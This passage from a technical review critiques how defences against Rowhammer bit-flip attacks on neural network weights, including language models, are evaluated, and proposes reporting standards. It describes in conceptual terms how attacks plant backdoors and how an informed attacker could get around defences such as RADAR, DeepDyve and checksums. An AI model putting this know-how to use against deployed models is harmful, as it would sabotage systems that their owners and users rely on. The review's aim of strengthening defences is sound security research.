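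Abumandour and colleagues also let the defence adapt by training the exits on the damage from CoarseHammer's own flips. The median number of flips rose to 10, but 99% of attack runs still succeeded. This step is a useful addition to an adaptive test, since it shows whether a defence failed only because its designers had prepared for the wrong attack.

The new result shows that the defence's large gains against the 2019 search came partly from the search itself, but it doesn't refute the 2023 tests. CoarseHammer can't plant a backdoor or choose which image a model gets wrong, so it provides no evidence about the targeted attacks that the defence was made for. The new test also used a different network and assumed that every chosen bit flips. On that network, the defence would force a saboteur to flip two to six more bits. An owner who fears backdoors would have to rely on the older results.

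### Defences that restrict the values

Some defences limit the effect of a changed parameter. The simplest is clipping. Ranger, a well-known example, records the largest value each activation layer produces on part of the training data and caps later values at that maximum. Hong and colleagues found in 2019 that such a cap removes most of the damage from flipped exponent bits in floating-point networks.

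A defence that works well in one number format can do nothing in another. Ranger did not change CoarseHammer's success rate on any of the six 8-bit image networks that Abumandour and colleagues tested. An 8-bit layer already clips its output to the range that eight bits can hold, and in 91% of the layers Ranger's limits were identical to that range. Flipping a high bit of a bias pushes a whole channel to the limit for every input, and clipping keeps it there. Abumandour and colleagues also tried stricter limits, set separately for each channel and applied to every operation. The attack's success rate fell from 89.8% to 66.5% on ResNet50 but stayed at 96.8% or higher on the other five networks.

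Piecewise weight clustering pushes the weights towards two values during training. When Tol and colleagues attacked a clustered ResNet-32 with 112 flips, they could reach a success rate of 43.4% with an accuracy of 89.7%, or a success rate of 98.5% with an accuracy of 9.9%. The second result is hardly a backdoor, because a ten-class model with 9.9% accuracy may well give the attacker's class for nearly every image, with or without the trigger. Tol and colleagues list clustering among the ineffective defences in their introduction, but their experiment supports the milder conclusion, which they also state, that clustering makes hidden backdoors harder to plant.

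Binarisation stores each weight in a single bit. Two studies of the same architecture and dataset seem to disagree about whether it is an effective defence. Tol and colleagues found that it was, because their attack can flip only one bit per memory page and a binarised ResNet-32 fills only 65 pages. Those 65 flips were not enough for a backdoor. *Aegis* ran TBT on a binarised ResNet-32 without the one-flip-per-page limit, and 50 flips or fewer gave a success rate of 94.8%, compared with 70.7% on the ordinary 8-bit network.

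Both results can be right. The protection that Tol and colleagues found depends on how many weak cells an attacker can find in one page, which can vary with the memory module or the hammering method. The 2019 search needs many more flips against the same binarisation. A test of only one goal, or only one hardware limit, would have missed one of these results.

### Looking where the defence doesn't

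Many defences rely on an assumption about which bits an attacker will choose. The table lists several of these defences and the attack each is open to. Most of the examples come from Abumandour and colleagues. Tol and colleagues discuss RADAR and DeepDyve.

| Defence | What it does | What an informed attacker could try |
|---|---|---|
| RADAR | Compares checksums of the top bits in groups of weights | Lower bits, or biases |
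| HASHTAG | Hashes the layers that a gradient search would pick | Other layers |
| NeuroPots | Plants decoy weights that attract a gradient search | A search that skips the decoys |
| HammerDodger, ObfusBFA | Move the parameters from time to time | Flips that do damage anywhere in a region |
| DeepDyve | Repeats a calculation if a second model disagrees | Flips that persist until the model reloads |

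The two teams didn't run the attacks in the right-hand column against the defences in the left, so these are only arguments, and some may be wrong. For instance, Tol and colleagues say their attack could escape RADAR by avoiding the top bits. But lower bits change a weight by less, so the attacker might need to flip many more of them. Finding the ratio R would require an experiment.

The argument against DeepDyve is the most certain, because it follows from how Rowhammer works. DeepDyve runs a checker model beside the main one. If the two disagree, DeepDyve runs the main model again and accepts the second answer. This catches a fault that disappears between the two runs. A Rowhammer flip stays in memory, so the second run repeats the first one's mistake.

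An attacker can also change the program instead of the parameters. FrameFlip, a 2024 attack, flips bits in a mathematical library that the inference software shares with other programs. A 2025 attack flips bits in the executable file that a compiler produces from a model. Both attacks make the model give wrong answers, but a checksum over the weights misses them because the weights are unchanged.

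BitShield is designed to counter attacks on compiled models by protecting the executable. As Abumandour and colleagues point out, it doesn't cover the large share of models that general-purpose software such as PyTorch, TensorFlow or llama.cpp loads at run time. Evaluators should therefore state whether the attacker could target program code. If not, the result supports a claim about protecting the weights, but not about the security of the whole system.

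### How 17,000 flips became 18

*Rotated Robustness* proposes a defence for language models called RoR. The paper's first version claimed that an attack that normally needs a handful of bit flips to make a model collapse would need over 17,000 if the model were protected by RoR.

The idea behind the defence is sound. In a language model, a few channels often carry values far larger than the rest. If a flip changes one weight by ΔW, and the input to that weight is x, the output changes by x × ΔW. A flip in a weight that meets an extreme channel therefore does extreme damage. RoR multiplies the inputs X by a rotation matrix Q and the weights W by its inverse, Qᵀ:

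XW = (XQ)(QᵀW)

The product is the same, but the rotation spreads each extreme value over many channels, so no single weight meets an enormous input.

The figure of 17,000 is best read as the number of bit flips that one particular plan needs. An attacker who knows a destructive flip in the original model could try to reproduce the same error in the rotated one. The rotation spreads a change of ΔW in one weight across a whole column of d weights, each of which changes by about ΔW/√d. Flipping the top bit of an 8-bit weight moves it by 128 steps. If d is 2,048, each rotated weight has to move by about 3 steps, which changes two or three of its stored bits on average. The plan then takes some 4,000 to 6,000 flips. This total depends mostly on the width of the layer, and it doesn't show whether a different attack could succeed with fewer flips.

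The first version's appendix reports an attack that needs fewer flips, in which the 2019 search ran on protected models with no knowledge of how the defence worked. Perplexity rose from below 10 to above 100 after 18 flips on Qwen2.5-7B, by 40 flips on Llama-3.2-1B and by 70 on Llama-2-7B. An attacker who knows the defence can run this search too, so that attacker can't need 17,000 flips to cause a collapse if someone who knows less needs only 18.

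The defence did help in these tests. The three unprotected models passed the same threshold after two to five flips, so RoR raised the number of flips needed by a factor of roughly 10 to 20. This is a good improvement, but much smaller than the headline figure.

The later version changed both the method and the claims.

| | First version | Later version |
|---|---|---|
| Rotation | Extreme channels only | All channels, with more mixing for the sensitive ones |
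| Rebuilding a one-bit fault | Over 17,000 flips, presented as the cost of a collapse | 1,906 to 12,197 bit changes, and explicitly no lower bound |
| Flips for the 2019 search to pass a perplexity of 100 | 18 to 70 on three models | 79 and 99 on two models, over 100 on six |
| Accuracy without an attack | "Lossless" | May change slightly when the weights return to 8 bits |

The new search results are better evidence for the defence because the search took the rotation into account. Although the attacker formally didn't know the defence, the search recalculated its gradients on the protected weights after every flip.

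The later version also compares RoR with QuaRot, a general rotation designed by other researchers to make low-precision models more accurate. Rebuilding took more effort with QuaRot than with RoR on all three models in that test. The search needed more flips to defeat RoR than QuaRot on three small models (79 versus 40, over 100 versus 43, and 99 versus 80), and neither method failed within 100 flips on the other five. Most of the benefit therefore seems to come from rotation itself, and the evidence for RoR's more selective design is limited to those three small models.

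The later version limits its tests to the 8-bit weights of linear layers. It excludes the normalization weights, the scales and the defence's own data, and the first version explains that RoR can't rotate normalization layers. These are among CoarseHammer's targets in language models. If a flip there adds an error E to the inputs, the protected layer computes

(X + E)Q(QᵀW) = XW + EW

which is the same wrong answer that an unprotected layer would give. The rotation protects against errors in the weights it covers and passes on errors that arrive from elsewhere. An attack on the normalization weights is the obvious next test.

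### A key in protected hardware

Duan and colleagues tested ParDef, their defence for stored model files, against three kinds of attack, so preparing for only one would not be enough. ParDef relies on a secret key in protected hardware. The key is a legitimate secret, and an evaluator can tell the attacker everything else about the method. But the claim of protection then holds only for machines with such hardware. A study should also measure how much protection remains if the key leaks, to show whether the model's security depends mostly on keeping the key secret.

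The key also makes a keyed checksum of the whole file a relevant alternative to ParDef, since hardware that can guard a key could use it to compute one. An attacker without the key couldn't forge this checksum, so it would reveal any change to the file before the model ran. ParDef's advantage would be that it can repair a damaged file when no clean copy is available. Comparing ParDef with a keyed checksum plus a backup copy would show how much that advantage is worth.

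ParDef protects a model only until it has loaded, so an attacker with Rowhammer could wait until then to attack. An owner who fears both file tampering and attacks on memory while the model runs therefore needs a second defence.

### Detectors, false alarms and the time to recover

A detector that finds every attack can still be useless if it raises many false alarms. If it wrongly flags one query in 10,000, a service that handles a million queries a day would get 100 false alarms a day. Its operators would probably soon ignore the detector or switch it off.

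The risk of a false alarm depends on what the detector examines. A checksum over fixed weights always gives the same result, so an alarm means that something has changed. It needs a new reference value whenever the owner updates the model. A detector that examines the model's behaviour has to distinguish an attack from an unusual input. SentiNet, for example, looks for images in which one small region dominates the decision. Tol and colleagues placed their trigger on four test images. A clean network still labelled all four correctly, but its decision relied more on the trigger when the trigger covered an important feature, such as a car's wheel. SentiNet could therefore raise an alarm on an unmodified model. Four images are too few to estimate a false-alarm rate, but they show why a detector needs tests on clean models with difficult inputs.

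What happens after an alarm matters too. RADAR sets a damaged group of weights to zero, which works when few groups are affected. The later version of *Rotated Robustness* tested it with random flips at a rate of 3 in 10,000 bits and groups of 512 weights. At that rate, the chance that a group contains a flipped top bit is

1 − (1 − 0.0003)⁵¹² ≈ 0.14

so about one group in seven would be damaged. Perplexity passed 100 in all 1,000 trials on each of four language models with RADAR. Without any defence, it did so in 0.1% to 3.4% of trials. The repair did far more harm than the flips. This was a much denser kind of corruption than RADAR was built for, as the study acknowledges, and RADAR did much better against small numbers of chosen flips. But an attacker who knows about the repair could try to trigger it on purpose.

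Reloading the model from disk is a safer repair, but it takes time, and the attacker can strike again. Let A be the time between a reload and the next successful attack, D the time until the detector notices, and R_t the time that the reload takes. The model then works correctly for a share of the time equal to

A / (A + D + R_t)

On the server that Abumandour and colleagues attacked, the full attack took 24 to 32 seconds, and the attacker could reuse the same memory each time the model was loaded. If each attack took 28 seconds, detection 2 and reloading 30, the model would be available and correct only 47% of the time. The detector would prevent nearly all wrong answers, but the repeated reloads would leave the service unavailable half the time. A report on a detector should therefore give at least the false-alarm rate on clean models, the delay before detection and the time to recover,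 as well as the share of attacks it catches.

### What a defence costs

Defences can lower a network's accuracy, increase its memory use and slow it down even if no one ever attacks. The next table gives the effects measured in two studies. FaR, a defence for language models, shifts work from the most important connections to less important ones. The figures for RoR come from the first version.

| Defence and models | Quality without an attack | Extra storage | Running time |
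|---|---|---|---|
| *Aegis*, image classifiers | 0.3 to 2.0 points less accuracy | 13% on VGG16, 221% on ResNet-32 | 41% to 54% shorter |
| Binarisation, image classifiers | 1.3 to 11.2 points less accuracy | None, the model shrinks | Not reported |
| RoR, language models | Perplexity up by 0 to 0.13 | 0.2% to 0.3% | 9% to 19% longer |
| RADAR, language models | No change | 50% | 63% to 84% longer |
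| FaR, language models | Perplexity up by 1.1 to 3.0 | 2% to 3% | 337% to 477% longer |

Random exits save time because many images leave the network early, but they also take up storage. The relative increase depends on the size of the model. On CIFAR-10, the exits add about 7 megabytes to a 58-megabyte VGG16 and about 4 megabytes to a 2-megabyte ResNet-32, tripling the ResNet's size. The attacker can target all of the added parameters.

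A defence's overhead also depends on who implements it. The RADAR paper reports less than 6 kilobytes of extra storage, assuming special hardware. The software version in the table stores one extra byte for every two-byte weight, which increases storage by 50%. Both figures are correct, but when a paper compares its own optimised code with an unoptimised reimplementation of a rival method, its own method will usually be faster.

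Extrapolated overheads need even more caution. Tol and colleagues estimated that weight encoding, which normally protects only the most sensitive layers, would take 834 seconds and 375 megabytes to protect a whole ResNet-34. They scaled up published figures and didn't build the system. They give the storage overhead as 446%, which appears to be relative to a model with 32-bit weights. Relative to the 8-bit version they attacked, it would be about 1,700%.

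General protection against Rowhammer is also an alternative to a defence built for neural networks. Citadel, which physically separates the memory of different programs, uses 7.2% more memory on average, and ZebRAM, which puts empty guard rows between rows of data, can use up to 50%. According to Abumandour and colleagues, either would stop CoarseHammer and every other Rowhammer attack from one program on another. A defence that has more overhead than Citadel and protects only the weights needs another advantage, such as protection against file tampering or lasers.

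Two undefended copies of VGG-11 can differ by a factor of 2.7 in the number of bit flips an attack needs. If a defence requires retraining, as binarisation and clustering do, doubling the flip count of one copy is therefore not yet evidence that it works. Random exits leave the original weights unchanged, which makes a comparison on one copy fairer, but the attack's sample of images still adds variation. The two smallest gains in the test of general damage, 2.0 and 2.1 times on VGG16, are too small to trust without repeats.

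Rare failures raise the same difficulty. In the random-flip test of the later *Rotated Robustness*, an unprotected Llama-2-7B failed once in 1,000 trials and the protected one never failed, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The result that supports the defence is the one on Qwen2.5-7B, where the unprotected model failed 34 times and the protected one never did, a difference far too large to put down to chance.

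## Reporting results so that studies can be compared

A flip count or success rate depends on all the choices described so far, so readers can compare two studies only if both report those choices. The form below has nine items and sets no minimum standard. A team that attacked one copy of one network can say so, and its claim then applies only to that copy.

| Item | What to write | Wrong conclusion if it is missing |
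|---|---|---|
| Attacker | What the attacker knows, what stays secret, which numbers and code are within reach, and whether the change happens on disk or in memory | A defence for stored files also protects the running model |
| Budget and goals | A maximum number of changes or several levels of damage, how answers are scored, and the result with no flips | A network is robust because its last few correct answers take many flips to remove |
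| Hardware | Simulation, recorded flip profile or real machine, with part number, date, hammering method and collateral flips | An attack with few flips is easy to carry out, and today's weak cells are a lasting limit |
| Models and formats | Architecture, task, size of the test set, undamaged accuracy, and the format of every stored number | A result for 8-bit weights also covers biases and scales |
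| Copies and attack sets | Trained copies, attacks per copy, the spread between copies, and runs that failed | A difference between two training runs is an effect of the defence |
| Search methods | Every search tried, its settings and effort, and the best result on each network | The model is robust, when the search was weak |
| Adaptive test | What the informed attacker changed, and the flips needed with and without the defence | The defence stops attackers, when it only stops plans made without it |
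| Costs | For the attack, one-time and repeated work. For the defence, accuracy, storage, running time, false alarms and recovery | A defence is practical because it blocks the attack |
| Released material | Trained weights, lists of flips, flip profiles, code and seeds | Two methods differ, when the studies attacked different networks |

### Figures that mislead on their own

The success rate with no flips also matters when judging a defence. Roy and colleagues tested a countermeasure that keeps a model's weights out of every memory page known to contain a weak cell. On the Micron module, it lowered the success rate of their own attack from 95% to 62% on an 8-bit ResNet-20, and from 90% to 49% on the 32-bit version. The trigger alone has the same 62% and 49% success rates on the undamaged networks, so the countermeasure removed everything that the flips had added. Without that comparison,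 the defence would look weak. It does make more than a third of the module's pages unavailable for weights.

An average over several budgets doesn't show how many flips it takes to damage the network. In one test of a defence, *Maximal Brain Damage Without Data or Optimization* reports the mean loss of accuracy over budgets of one to ten flips, with three runs for each budget. Suppose an undefended network loses 70 points at the second flip, and a defence delays that loss until the sixth. The mean loss over the ten budgets is 63 points without the defence and 35 with it. A different defence that let the network lose 39 points at the second flip and nothing afterwards would also average about 35. An attacker limited to five flips would cause no loss under the first defence but a 39-point loss under the second. Reporting the loss at each of the ten budgets would show this difference.

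Reporting loss as well as accuracy can distinguish kinds of damage to a language model that produce the same accuracy score. *BitFlipScope* (2025), which locates and repairs corrupted parts of language models, reports both for the MMLU knowledge test. Its loss measure is cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the correct answer. A model that has lost its knowledge, or its access to it, and gives all four answers equal probability scores about 25%, with a loss of ln 4, or about 1.39. A model that gives nearly all the probability to answer A on every question also scores about 25%, but its loss is far higher because it is confidently wrong on about three questions out of four.

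### Running a rival's method or copying its numbers

Roy and colleagues ran ROBBIN and two older attacks with the same flip profiles and matching triggers, so neither the profiles nor the triggers can explain any difference in results. Rerunning older attacks in this way is the right design when the ranking of attacks is the main claim, and when the expected difference is no larger than the variation between modules or trained copies.

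Rerunning a rival's method can still produce an unfair comparison. On VGG-16, Tol and colleagues' attack reached about 63% in the rerun, compared with 91% in their own paper. Before ranking a rival, a team should reproduce the rival's published result in the original setting, or explain why it can't. Otherwise readers can't tell whether a poor result is due to the method or the reimplementation.

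Backdoor attacks also produce two results, the success rate and the accuracy on normal images, and an attacker can often raise one by lowering the other. ROBBIN's search sets a lower limit on accuracy, while the older attacks set none. The ranking on the 8-bit ResNet-20 is still clear, because ROBBIN did better on both measures. When neither attack leads on both, a fair comparison is between their success rates at the same loss of accuracy, such as five percentage points.

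For their attack on graphics memory, Lin and colleagues instead copied the flip counts of four earlier attacks from the original papers, which they disclose in a note under their table. They also reran one of the four, *GPUHammer*, so the effect of copying can be measured. On the same type of card, the new attack produced 7,155 times as many flips as the copied *GPUHammer* count, but only 2,602 times as many as the rerun. The copied count therefore overstates the improvement by a factor of almost three.

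The headline claim of up to 500 times more flips than the best earlier attack also compares results from two different cards, an A5000 and an A6000. On the A6000 alone, the ratio is about 151. No plausible difference in setup would reverse a ranking with a gap that large, so copied numbers are good enough for ranking the attacks, but not for calculating the exact ratio.

Copying published results for a rival method is acceptable when its code or hardware is unavailable, the goal and scoring match, the table marks every copied number, and the gap between results is much larger than differences in setup could explain. Flip counts for the undefended VGG-11 models discussed earlier differed by a factor of up to 2.7, so a copied count that is double or half the new one doesn't show that either method is better.

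### One table, checked against the form

*ObfusBFA* (Yan, Qiu and Zhang, 2025) compares its defence with three others on a ResNet-32 trained on CIFAR-10. The defence inserts dummy neurons and layers that don't change the network's outputs but move the real weights to new positions, so an attacker's list of bits points to the wrong places. The table gives the success rates of two targeted attacks, TBT and TA-LBF.

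| Defence | Change in accuracy, points | Success of TBT | Success of TA-LBF |
|---|---|---|---|
| BIN (binary weights) | −2.26 | 94.8% | 100% |
| RA-BNN (binary weights and activations) | −1.71 | 74.5% | 100% |
| Aegis (random exits) | −1.26 | 19.9% | 6.3% |
| ObfusBFA | +0.01 | 8.11% | 1.9% |

Yan and colleagues conclude that ObfusBFA performs best. They give no source for the rivals' figures in this comparison, although they say that another comparison, on general damage, uses numbers from the rivals' papers. All nine figures for the three rivals are identical to those published with *Aegis* in 2023, so the first three rows almost certainly come from a different experiment than the fourth.

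| | 2023 experiment | *ObfusBFA* experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of the undefended network | 92.79% | 84.38% |
| TBT, flips | At most 50 | 147 |
| TBT, success without a defence | 70.7% | 76.78% |
| TA-LBF, flips | At most 50 | 10.92 on average |
| TA-LBF, success without a defence | 100% | 100% |

ObfusBFA faced more flips from TBT and probably fewer from TA-LBF, so the differences don't all favour one side. Before any attack, the networks differ in accuracy by more than eight points, several times the accuracy lost by adding any defence in the table. *ObfusBFA* shares two of its three authors with *Aegis*, so they could probably have run both defences on one network.

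The 2026 version, in which Yan and colleagues add experiments, repeats the table unchanged. It supplies three of the items on the form well and the others partly or not at all.

| Item | What the paper supplies |
|---|---|
| Attacker | Clear. The attacker knows the original model, the training data and the method, but not the random draws or the transformed model |
| Budget and goals | The flips used in each attack, but no common budget or graded goals |
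| Hardware | Rowhammer as the assumed method, with no memory module or flip profile |
| Models and formats | Architectures and datasets, but not the size of the test subset, and no number format beside the table |
| Copies and attack sets | One result per network, with no repeated training |
| Search methods | One search for general damage and several targeted attacks |
| Adaptive test | Included, with extra flips around each chosen bit |
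| Costs | Running time, memory and storage |
| Released material | No link to code or trained models |

The missing details affect how to read the numbers. Yan and colleagues tested on a subset of images because some experiments were slow, which may be why the undamaged accuracy of an ImageNet ResNet-50 is 75.84%, 85.00%, 87.50% or 91.67% in different experiments. In one test of attacks on program code, the undamaged accuracy of a VGG16 changed from 98.24% in the 2025 version to 95.31% in the 2026 version, while its accuracy under attack stayed the same to two decimals. Readers could find out why if the model and test set were released.

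The sample for TA-LBF may be very small. In the adaptive test, several success rates are 0.99%, 1.98% or 2.97%, which match one, two and three successes in 101 images. If the 1.9% in the comparison also comes from two successes in about a hundred images, its 95% confidence interval runs from 0.2% to 7% and includes the 6.3% listed for Aegis.

The 8.11% success rate for TBT is hard to interpret for a different reason. On a ten-class test, an undamaged classifier assigns about 10% of the images to each class. If the success rate counts all test images, 8.11% may mean that the flips had no effect, which would be the best possible result for the defence. Measuring the trigger's success rate with no flips would show whether this is the case.

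Neither column shows how the defences hold up against an informed attacker. In the 2023 evaluation, TA-LBF succeeded against Aegis on this network 60.8% of the time once the attack took the exits into account, up from 6.3%. For ObfusBFA, the informed attacker flips every bit within 3 to 11 positions of each original target, and the success rates on ResNet-32 stayed about the same. That attack is unlikely to reach the moved weights, because a single dummy filter in the first group of layers of a standard ResNet-32 adds 16 × 3 × 3 = 144 weights and shifts the layers after it by at least that many. In a stronger test, the attacker would guess likely shifts or use an attack that works with flips anywhere in a region, such as CoarseHammer.

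The table also covers only the two attacks tested in both studies, and both change only the final layer. It omits ProFlip because Yan and colleagues didn't test it. It also omits T-BFA, which they did test and which still succeeded 21.4% of the time with three flips against ObfusBFA on this network. BIN and RA-BNN come last, but their designers built them to prevent general damage, which the table doesn't measure.

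The fourth row supports only the conclusion that, on one ResNet-32, moving the weights made two attack plans written for the old positions fail almost completely, with practically no loss of accuracy. The table doesn't show that ObfusBFA protects better than Aegis. A direct test would take little work, because both defences leave the values of the original weights unchanged. A team could train five copies of one network, apply each defence separately to every copy, and run TBT, TA-LBF, ProFlip and CoarseHammer with the same budgets, adapting each attack to the defence.

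The comparison on general damage has different gaps. Its source is clear, but 7 of the 16 entries for the four rivals are blank because the rivals' papers didn't report them. ObfusBFA is listed as preventing 100% of the attack, although ResNet-20's accuracy fell from 85.36% to 82.53% in the main test. "Prevented" must therefore allow for some loss, and the paper doesn't say how much.

### Standards from neighbouring fields

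Researchers who study attacks on a model's inputs met the same problems earlier. Hector and colleagues draw this parallel and cite *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019), by Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, which includes a checklist for such evaluations. It recommends describing the attacker precisely, adapting attacks to the defence, checking that a larger budget never makes an attack weaker, and releasing code and trained models. Most of this advice applies directly to attacks on stored weights, but evaluations of those attacks also need to report which stored bits the attacker can change and how results vary between trained copies of the model. An input attacker can usually set every pixel to any value within the limit, while Rowhammer can reach only the weak cells of one memory module. The effect of a weight attack also depends strongly on which trained copy it hits.

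RobustBench, a public ranking of image classifiers begun in 2020, goes further by standardising the test. It measures accuracy under AutoAttack, a set of four attacks that needs no tuning, with the same limit on pixel changes for every model in a category. Anyone can download the ranked models, and a stronger attack can lower a model's published score. Shared models and open correction would suit bit-flip studies too, because one released VGG-11 in that field has already turned out to be unrepresentative.

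RobustBench's single limit on perturbation size would be harder to apply to weight attacks. A change of 8/255 per pixel is the same constraint for every classifier, but ten bit flips can be trivial on one memory module and impossible on another. RobustBench also generally excludes defences that use randomness when they answer, because the standard attacks can give misleading estimates of their robustness. That rule would exclude Aegis, so to cover such defences, a ranking for weight attacks would need repeated queries and attacks that average over the random draws. RobustBench ranks particular trained models, and a similar ranking for bit flips would be little help in comparing architectures or training methods unless it required several trained copies of each model.

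Papers could describe the effort an attack takes in the way hardware certification does. Under the Common Criteria, an international scheme for certifying security products, laboratories that test smart cards rate an attack by the time, expertise, knowledge of the product, access to samples and equipment it takes. They score developing the attack separately from repeating it. This separation suits Rowhammer. Roy and colleagues describe building the map of weak cells as the main one-time task, while placing and hammering the chosen pages must be repeated for each deployment. In Tol and colleagues' DDR3 experiment, profiling took 94 minutes and each later flip took 0.4 seconds. Reporting only the second number makes the first attack on a machine look much easier than it is.

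The scheme's final step, which adds the points into one rating, is less useful for research. Two attacks can reach the same total when one needs an expensive laser and the other needs only a rented server, yet they require different defences. A rating also becomes outdated when someone finds a better hammering pattern. Figures for Rowhammer are scarce, and the Rowhammer entries in the cost and success tables of Liu and colleagues are blank.

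The same survey has a more useful list for the attacker item. It separates bit flips, bits forced to 0 or 1, random changes to a byte, skipped instructions, other execution faults, and values stuck at 0 or 1. A study can name one of these and state how many faults occur, where they can occur, in which direction, and how long they last. A description such as "Up to 20 flips in 8-bit weights, from 0 to 1 only, lasting until the model reloads" fits in an abstract. A program can also take such a description as input, as the verifier of Zhang and colleagues does.

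Hector and colleagues' recommendations come closest to a protocol for bit flips, and the team released its code. As of late 2026, there doesn't appear to be a shared benchmark of models, flip profiles and attacks.

### Objections to a common standard

Repeated runs on large models take a lot of computation, and searches that account for hardware take even more. ROBBIN tries up to 20 memory pages for each page of the model. For a 32-bit ResNet-20 with 265 pages, that means at most 5,300 evaluations of the network. An 8-bit language model with eight billion parameters fills almost two million pages, so the limit is about 39 million evaluations. No one could run the full search on a model that large, but the search normally stops much earlier. On ResNet-20, it reached its target after hammering 33 to 46 pages.

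The form only requires a team to state what it tested, such as "one public copy, ten attacks, 500 questions". This takes no extra work and lets readers judge how widely the result applies. A team can also measure how results vary between copies of a small model of the same type, and say that it has no such evidence for the large one. The objection does apply to a rule requiring five trained copies from everyone, because only the largest laboratories could then publish on language models.

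Few teams have the same vulnerable memory, but they can share flip profiles. Tol and colleagues found 381,962 flips in 128 megabytes. Each flip takes 31 bits to record, 30 for the position and one for the direction, so the whole profile fits in about 1.5 megabytes. Roy and colleagues have published the code for ROBBIN, which others could run on shared profiles. A profile can identify a particular memory module, so teams should publish those of laboratory machines and keep those of servers in use private.

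*SLasH-DSA* (2025), which uses Rowhammer against a digital signature scheme, shows how to build software for this. Its framework can either hammer memory with a recorded pattern or set the chosen bit directly. Setting the bit directly lets a team without vulnerable memory test every part of an attack except the hammering, but the results must be labelled "simulated flips". The researchers also found that a widely used tool, Blacksmith, tends to produce patterns that need unrealistically large blocks of contiguous memory. They split the patterns into pieces that need only 1 or 4 megabytes and tested whether the flips recurred. A shared profile should therefore state how much contiguous memory its pattern needs, or other teams may count flips that a real attacker could not cause.

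The most serious objection to any fixed test is that designers will tune their defences to it. A ranking based only on the 2019 search, for example, would have greatly overrated random exits as a defence against general damage, judging by their later test against CoarseHammer.

A benchmark can reduce this risk by keeping part of the test open. The fixed part uses the same models, flip profiles and older attacks each year, so it shows whether a new method improves on earlier ones. For the open part, someone outside the defence's team designs an attack after seeing the defence. The published score is the worst result from either part. The organisers can also withhold some flip profiles, so that a defence tuned to the public memory modules is also tested on unfamiliar ones. For very small networks, a proof like those of Zhang and colleagues avoids the problem because it covers every change within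 the stated limit. Their proofs so far cover flips in only one parameter at a time.
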